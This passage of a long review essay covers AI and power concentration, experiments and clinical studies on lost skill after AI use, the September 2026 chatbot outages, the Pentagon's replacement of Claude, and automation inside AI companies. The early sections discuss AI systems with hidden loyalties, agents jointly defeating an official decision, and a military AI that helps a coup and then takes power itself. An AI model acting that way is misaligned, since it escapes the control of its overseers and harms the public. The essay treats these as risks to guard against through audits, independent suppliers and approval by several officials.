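Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or create hidden loyalties. They also recommend that independent experts audit the systems and that security be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with them. They say governments should make sure that no single person can command enough military AI to stage a coup, buy military AI from several suppliers, and avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project.

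Only some of these measures belong to machine learning security.

| Condition | Would testing the AI system help? | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | Partly: tests could show whether it refuses illegal orders, but not who should have authority over it | Laws on its use; approval by several officials |
| Hidden loyalties | Yes, if auditors have enough skill and access | Several independent suppliers |
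| Exclusive access | Hardly, because nothing is wrong with the system | Sharing access; disclosing what systems can do |

Using several suppliers is safer because copies of the same AI system are likely to make the same choice. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of joining, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 join is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If 20 copies of one AI system replace them, and all the copies behave alike, a 20% chance that the system obeys gives the plot a 20% chance of success. The plot is then more likely to succeed, even though each copy is much less likely to obey than each commander was to join. If the plot instead needs four independent systems to obey, each with a 20% chance of doing so, its chance of success falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

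Real commanders influence each other, and AI systems from different companies may share weaknesses, so the members of neither group would be fully independent of one another. AI could also make coups harder, because a system that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better check than a frightened or ambitious officer.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes how officials could keep their legal powers over important computing systems but lose practical control. AI agents with separately approved permissions could together defeat an official decision. The paper's evidence is a small model worked out by hand, which shows that this is logically possible but not how often it would happen.

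### Objections to the coup scenario

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but point out that a government cannot change a supplier's contract on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their access or their share of decisions. They also expect many would-be plotters to be opportunists who would never try unless the means were already available.

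Good rules for when an AI system should refuse an order may be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and the system would have to obey one of them. It might also lack the information to recognise that an order was illegal. If it refused whenever it had doubts, it could be useless in a real emergency.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrated nor widespread access to powerful AI is automatically safe, since powerful systems may be harder to monitor when many people have them. Davidson and colleagues want several independent organisations to have access, not necessarily the whole public. This compromise might work, but the organisations would have to be independent enough to oppose each other.

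Sienicki and Sienicki add that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts either must also explain how the power would do harm and why courts, elections or rivals would fail to correct it. Davidson and colleagues partly explain this by describing scenarios in which each check might fail. They are less specific about how likely these failures are and make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

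The scenario also depends on how soon AI replaces human soldiers. Militaries could keep them for decades, or keep enough of them to stop a coup. A leader might also misjudge the AI. If its goals differed from the leader's, it could help with the coup and then take power itself. That outcome would also be bad for everyone else, but the risk of it gives a cautious leader a reason not to attempt a coup.

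### What analogies and scenarios can support

A coup with robot soldiers could happen only if AI became capable enough, the military adopted it, its safeguards were weak, someone wanted power, and that person got past everybody who might intervene. If each of these five steps had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 8%. These figures are invented, and other routes would add to the total probability of a coup, but the example shows how a vivid and plausible story can still be unlikely because it depends on several steps.

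Scenarios are also useful for prevention, because a safeguard has to block only one necessary step. For example, a government can require several people to approve military orders without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Safeguards that are easy to adopt are therefore much better justified than any particular forecast.

Historical analogies provide real data, but only from situations in which people were still necessary. The oil research supports the moderate claim that rulers with a large independent income can resist demands for democracy for decades. The stronger claim, that governments would abandon their citizens once AI could replace them, goes beyond anything that has happened in an oil state. Myerson's account of office work is closer to what AI can do now, but nobody has tested it on historical data.

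As AI spreads, researchers could track how much tax revenue comes from wages, how many people must agree before a government can use force, and whether public spending on education falls where AI replaces workers. Countries will adopt AI at different speeds, so comparing them could provide a control group, which Haber and Menaldo's study of oil lacked.

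## Experiments and clinical studies of skill after the AI is removed

In the models of lost skill, people who rely on AI practise less and become worse at working without it. To test this assumption directly, researchers usually let people work with AI for a while, then take it away and measure their unaided performance. A control group does the same work without AI throughout.

A lower score in the AI group does not always mean that anyone has lost skill. Suppose both groups can solve 50% of the problems at the start, and an hour later the controls solve 70% and the AI users 60%. The AI users have improved, but they learned less than the controls because they practised less. If they had dropped to 45%, they would have lost skill. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they also test people at the start.

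People tested just after losing their AI may score low because they are surprised or annoyed, rather than because they are less able. A test a week or a month later is better evidence of lasting harm.

### Pilots and the "ironies of automation"

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators of automated industrial plants get too little practice to be well prepared for the hardest situations. Engineers automate the routine work, so operators mostly watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but later ones would not have that experience.

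Airline pilots became the standard example. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots used to automated cockpits could still handle the controls fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. If other professions follow this pattern, people may keep their routine technique but lose some of the judgement they need in an emergency.

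Not every tool has this effect. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. Neither tool is a close precedent for chatbots, because calculators and navigation apps each do one narrow task, while a chatbot can also do the reasoning and the writing.

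### Fractions and reading with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. The AI group could use a chatbot, GPT-5, for the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and a wrong answer carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

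The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the controls solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The researchers' exclusions may have inflated this gap. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped participants who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. Counting people who failed an attention check, they dropped 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 AI users. If everyone they dropped would have solved none of the last three problems, the full groups would have averaged about 54% for the controls and 55% for the AI users. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the exclusions could account for the whole gap.

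The second experiment fixed this flaw. Its 667 participants first solved three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used the results to exclude 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which was removed at the same point as the AI group's chatbot. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the controls 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

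Results varied with how people said they had used the chatbot:

| Main use of the chatbot | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers directly | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Controls (no chatbot) | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. Hints may be harmless and direct answers harmful, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, and different kinds of people may have chosen differently. Those who ignored the chatbot worked in almost the same conditions as the controls, yet they solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the controls. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although the groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems. Some of the people who asked for answers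 may have been less motivated from the start.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The AI group had the chatbot for the first five questions and the controls did not, then both groups answered three more without it. The AI group answered 76% of the last three correctly and the controls 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the controls 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. This is clearer evidence that people gave up more easily, though the analysis included only 168 people.

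Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. The AI users may instead have missed out on practice or become impatient. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. Participants also earned the same amount whatever they scored, which gave them little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or grows with daily use.

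### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something for their work. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

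The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had more practice. Programmers who supervise AI need this skill to notice when its code is wrong.

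Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them into six patterns:

| Pattern of AI use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
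| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are too small to rank, and people again chose their own approach. But the table suggests that people can still learn when AI writes the code. The two highest scorers let the AI do the coding and then took the time to understand it.

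In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the control group used AI even though they were told not to. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%, and the researchers eventually moved to another platform where they could record participants' screens. Online studies without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI, because some of their control participants are secretly using it.

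### Slower learning on logic puzzles

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 participants at the start as well as the end. The task was to arrange six objects in order by following five rules. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, and then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object, for a small deduction in points. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have no AI, AI with a smaller deduction per request, or AI with a larger one.

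All three groups improved between the first and last phases. The group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the expensive-AI group 1.66 and the cheap-AI group 1.32. The difference between no AI and cheap AI is weak evidence because it passes only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had used cheap AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI. If the AI did any harm, it slowed people's learning rather than reducing the skill they already had.

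Wu and colleagues also measured how long each person worked alone in the middle phase before asking for help. People who worked alone longer improved more, but the number of requests they made did not predict their improvement. An extra minute of working alone was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. This fits the idea behind the knowledge-collapse model, that AI does harm by reducing effort. But the researchers did not assign people to work alone for longer, so more determined participants may have both worked alone longer and improved more.

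### When AI help improved learning

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any similar tool. Everyone then took a test without AI. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

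Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the controls, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders also rated their unaided essays more highly. The effect on students who actually used AI was, if anything, larger, because about 30% of those allowed to use it chose not to.

Differences in the instructions may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their results on later tests would affect their pay. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues paid all participants the same and did not warn them that the chatbot would be removed. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of the AI group mainly asked for answers. Among Contractor and Reyes's AI users, only 9% mainly had the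 AI do the work, and most used it to get explanations.

Most paid work is closer to Shen and Tamkin's experiment, since employers usually reward people for finishing a task rather than for what they learn from it. Office workers may therefore fare worse than the students who were trying to learn. Contractor and Reyes do cite some encouraging workplace evidence. In one study, senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not.

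*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes handing over a task from handing over practice, which may help explain this. A senior lawyer who lets AI write a routine document has already written hundreds, but a junior lawyer who does the same may miss the experience that would have made her good at writing them.

### Designing AI that leaves people some work

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials that varied the kind of help people received. The best-known, by Bastani and colleagues, involved about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who used an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Other students used the same model with instructions to give hints rather than solutions. They did 127% better on the practice problems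 than students without AI, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had practiced without AI.

The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they did not make the students better at mathematics than ordinary practice did. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both versions very successful.

AI can do more good when the learner has to do the task and the AI comments on it. In a trial with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, enough to take an average person past about five-sixths of the comparison group.

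Withholding too much help can also backfire. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, some received specific directions for improving their work and others only prompts to reflect on it. The odds of revising the work were almost three times as high for students given specific directions. Beginners may not know what to do with a question such as "How could this be clearer?"

Few of these trials show whether the effects last. One exception, which Fan also describes, followed 120 students who had studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. By contrast, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI helped people while they used it but left them neither better nor worse afterwards.

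The wider literature is also weak. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard, and another review that found signs of publication bias, where journals publish a skewed selection of results.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

Studies of doctors come closer to measuring skill at work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around possible adenomas on the video. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

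*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. Allowing for chance, the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

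This finding is observational, although the centres were part of a randomised trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others. That trial can show whether doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it during the same period. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software arrived, so other changes could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classifies the finding as a "signal" that needs further testing.

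One such change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the spare capacity to treat people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which barely changed the result, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried.

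The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, slightly below their rate before they had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Either the software did not make up for whatever the doctors had lost, or something else, such as a different mix of patients, had lowered the rate both with and without the software.

If the doctors really did get worse, comparing only the rates from the later months would overstate the benefit of AI. The rate in those months was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, but the earlier rate was 28.4%, so the centre may have gained nothing. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way, by comparing it with doctors who had already become used to it.

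Researchers suspect that doctors who expect help from AI become less attentive. In a separate experiment, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A doctor who has stopped scanning the edges of the screen still knows what an adenoma looks like, so this kind of decline might be easier to reverse than forgetting.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having already done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

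The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps are growths in the bowel, and adenomas are one type.) The results were:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

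The result for inexperienced doctors is hard to interpret because they were still learning. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. The three of the seven doctors who started with the lowest detection rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, so the group's average would have risen even if nobody had improved. On average, about 17 months passed between the doctors' examinations in the first and last phases, and ordinary experience gained in that time could have hidden some harm from the AI. The patients had also changed, with more older people and fewer cases of inflammatory bowel disease.

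The experienced doctors are a better comparison with the Polish study, but they found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have distrusted the software or found its alerts annoying. If they paid little attention to it, they had no reason to become dependent on it.

### Can both colonoscopy studies be right?

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
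| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while still using AI on others | After a period of AI use had ended |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change |
| Main weakness | A sudden change in patient numbers | Doctors gained experience during the study |

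Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for the whole period. The studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors switched between AI and unaided work from day to day, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gave up its software, but less so for one that used it every day and occasionally lost access because of a fault.

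The size of the growths may also matter. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. If doctors leave the smallest growths to the software, they would mainly get worse at finding those without it, and the Norwegian measure excludes growths under 5 millimetres. In the Polish data, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination, which are more dangerous, hardly changed (0.062 before the software was introduced and 0.063 after). The two studies would be consistent if doctors had become worse only at finding small growths that are less likely to become cancer.

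The Norwegian study's finding of "no significant change" also does not rule out a meaningful decline. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland, so a larger study might still detect a decline.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors in clinics with AI maintained their unaided detection rates over three years, and doctors with high rates kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues point out that such a long study has the same problem as their own, since doctors may improve with experience whether or not they use AI.

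Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to lose their skills quickly and permanently. They don't establish whether doctors become less careful on days when they expect to have AI but don't.

### Practice without AI

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter published under the same title. They argue that a doctor who spends less effort spotting adenomas may spend more on examining the bowel thoroughly or deciding what to treat. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular "AI-off" practice, in real examinations or simulations, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without AI. Another letter recommended AI-off sessions for trainees.

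In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori compared their result with a 2016 study in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. But they described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for careful trials to test whether the effect was real.

If AI helps doctors find adenomas, practising without it can harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If that figure held in everyday practice, then in every 100 examinations without AI, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight patients whose adenomas AI would have helped them find. Practising on simulators would avoid this harm, though a recorded video may not require the same attention as a real patient. Several studies of everyday practice have found little or no benefit from AI. If they are right, practising without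 it would do patients almost no harm.

None of these studies tested how much practice without AI is enough to maintain skill. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning its doctors to work without AI for, say, one day a week or one day a month, and comparing their unaided performance after a year.

### AI that does the whole job

None of these experiments or clinical studies tests an AI that does a whole job. Colonoscopy software only marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and removes the growths, so she practises most of her skills on every patient, but she would practise none of them if a machine did the entire examination. The chatbots in the fraction and programming experiments could do the whole task, but people used them for less than an hour.

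Labour-replacing AI could therefore have much larger effects. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn even less from AI agents that write code with little input, because users no longer have to think about what to ask. Their experiment did not test this prediction, since it used an assistant that people had to consult through a chat window.

The studies are also poorly suited to detecting whether newcomers fail to acquire skills. Every doctor in the Norwegian study had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and the Polish doctors had been practising for an average of almost 28 years. None of them had learned the job with AI from the first day, so the studies include no equivalent of Bainbridge's later generation of operators, who have never run the plant by hand.

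A better study would follow new trainees for several years. Hospitals could introduce AI at different times, in a random order, and test everyone without it every few months. Researchers could then separate the effect of AI from that of experience, and compare people who had lost a skill with people who had never learned it. The study would have to start soon, because once every hospital uses AI, there will be no trainees working without it to compare with.

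AI researchers have paid little attention to the problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found 10 on threats to people's thinking or mental health, and none on the loss of skills. A keyword search can miss relevant work, and researchers in education and medicine publish elsewhere. Even so, AI developers test what users can still do without AI much less often than they test their systems' abilities.

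## Outages, automation inside AI companies, and who owns the systems

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within 80 minutes of one another. Many people who normally worked with AI had to work without it, as in the experiments on unaided performance, but there was no control group and nobody measured how well they did.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

The times below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The time ChatGPT's problems ended comes from *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a report in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor. The first errors appeared at 9:23 a.m. in New York, which was mid-afternoon in most of Europe.

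| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 15:17, with further errors until 16:55 | A routing error |

All three services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. Single outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received more than 40,000 reports about OpenAI, according to LADbible's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude down as AI services experience outage* (2026). That figure counts people who complained, so it doesn't measure how many lost access or how much the outage harmed them.

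Some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini. Google never reported an outage, and CircleID found no matching event in the company's service history, so the evidence for a fourth failure is much weaker.

None of the services failed completely. Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* that most Claude models had recovered by 15:49, except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) adds that Claude's Sonnet model kept working and that people could often continue sessions they had already started. The magazine Monitor gave modest examples of the effects in Slovenia, where people could not use ChatGPT to proofread and programmers who relied on Claude had to write their own code again.

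### Did the failures share a cause?

A SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis is the most plausible link between the Claude and Grok outages. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, but Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, found that the company had not named the partners or explained the underlying fault. Anthropic is certainly one of the partners, since it agreed in May 2026 to use the data centre's entire capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. But if Anthropic was using all of it, Grok must have been running elsewhere, so a single fault would have had to affect more than one site to disrupt both.

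ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the other two. ITPro reported that some users thought people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A sudden surge in traffic could expose a routing error, but OpenAI did not say that this had happened.

A failure at a shared cloud or network supplier could have brought down all three services, but Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major failures at the time, according to CircleID. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* noted that none of the AI companies had linked the incidents. The outages may have overlapped by coincidence, or the services may share a component that does not appear on public status pages.

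The companies' own outage times suggest that keeping one chatbot as a backup for another would have been of some use that day. A firm that normally used Claude could have switched to ChatGPT for the first 80 minutes of Claude's outage, and would then have lost both for about half an hour. The AI Downside concludes that such a backup was useless. The site is more convincing when it says that customers have no reliable way to check whether two services depend on the same data centre.

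Paying for a backup AI service helps much less if it can fail at the same time as the main one. Suppose two services are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a data centre they share, both are down at once for about 44 hours a year. Customers can't tell which case they are in from the brands or the 99% reliability figures.

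### Inconvenience and dependence

A programmer who had to write her own code for three hours during an outage was inconvenienced, but she was dependent on Claude only if she could no longer do the work acceptably without it. Reports of the outages mostly describe which services failed, not which work stopped, so we can't tell from them how many people were dependent and how many were only inconvenienced.

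The length of an outage also matters. An office that gets through a morning without AI by postponing work might be unable to manage for two weeks, just as a household with a full freezer can cope with a power cut of three hours but not one of three days.

Suppose an insurance office receives 400 claims in an eight-hour day. With AI, its staff can process up to 480 a day, but by hand they can process only 100. A three-hour outage leaves about 113 unprocessed claims, which the staff can clear in about 11 working hours once the AI is working again. An outage of ten working days leaves 3,000, which take more than seven weeks to clear. Customers might barely notice the short outage, but after the long one some would wait weeks for money they need to repair a roof.

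An office could learn how dependent it is by measuring three things before a real outage:

- **Time to recover.** How long would it take for the work, and not just the AI service, to return to normal after outages of an hour, a day and a month?
- **Manual fallback.** How much of the work can the present staff do without AI, and how many more mistakes do they make?
- **Independent suppliers.** Could another service take over, and does it use the same data centres, cloud companies or underlying model?

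The second measurement needs to be repeated regularly, because the figure of 100 claims a day could fall to 40 as older staff, who learned the job before AI, retire.

All three measurements apply whether a service goes down because of a broken cable or a denial-of-service attack.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

A customer can also lose access to an AI system permanently. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic could not agree on a contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses of its models connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

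On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). Anthropic sued, and in September an appeals court upheld the military blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

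The department took months to carry out the order. It used Claude for research and intelligence analysis, partly through Maven, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. It planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean report that draws on the BBC. It missed that date because Claude was already part of several systems. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. By 5 October, just over seven months after the order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Prensa Libre carried the story in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

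Michael admitted that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute. He said any supplier might have fallen behind its rivals, and the department now wants several suppliers. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael was a party to the dispute, so he had reason to make the change sound easy. It was harder for some users, including parts of the National Security Agency, which lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

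The case is good evidence that a large customer can become tied to one supplier even while AI does only a small part of its work. It is weaker evidence of dependence on AI itself. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models rather than human analysts, so the switch did not test whether the analysts could still do the work alone.

It is also unclear which side had more power. Anthropic refused to change its terms for the Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers in the world, and the Pentagon took more than half a year to leave. But it did leave, and it also penalised Anthropic. A small hospital would have neither the staff to make such a switch nor the power to blacklist its supplier. The Pentagon could also choose among OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. If there had been only one capable supplier, the Pentagon would have had to accept that company's terms, go without, or use the law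 to force the company to change them.

### Automation inside AI companies

AI companies have the best access to new models and many staff who know how to use them, so they are a sensible place to look for early signs of automation. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI examined research tasks given to its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October results ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that serves them to users.

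A rise of this kind can change people's work faster than the percentages suggest. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take her three hours, and spends half an hour checking each result. At a success rate of 23%, the agent saves her 6.9 hours of work, but checking takes 5 hours, so she gains about 2 hours. At 46%, it saves her 13.8 hours for the same amount of checking, so she gains almost 9 hours, more than four times as much.

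OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that somebody chose to give to an agent, and people presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail. The figure therefore does not mean that AI could do 46% of a researcher's job. Deciding which experiment is worth running may also matter more than the three hours of coding that follow, even if the decision takes only ten minutes.

Google DeepMind's figures from the same month sound less dramatic. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The two companies measured different things, so we can't tell from their figures which is further ahead. For example, a programmer who describes a change, rejects the AI's first attempt and accepts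 its second would count towards Google's 88%, even though she wrote none of the code.

The same shift seems to be happening elsewhere. An MIT study of more than 20 companies found that staff had moved into supervisory roles. This is reassuring about jobs and, for now, about control, since a supervisor can still stop the AI. But supervisors also need the skill to find errors, which is where Shen and Tamkin's AI users lagged most. Counting how many changes involve a human doesn't show whether that person would notice a serious mistake. A company could test this by occasionally planting errors in the AI's work and recording how many its supervisors catch.

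AI companies could also become dependent on their own products. An engineer who normally repairs software with an AI coding tool might lose it when the tool itself needs repair. Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, both failed on 3 September. The companies restored them within about three hours, so at least some of their engineers could work without the tools or had access to models that still worked.

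Competition gives these companies a strong reason to go further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's stock market filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI do the work of improving AI. He says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That resembles the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. But such filings list whatever might hurt investors, so this one is better evidence of what the company fears than of what will happen.

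### Who votes at Anthropic

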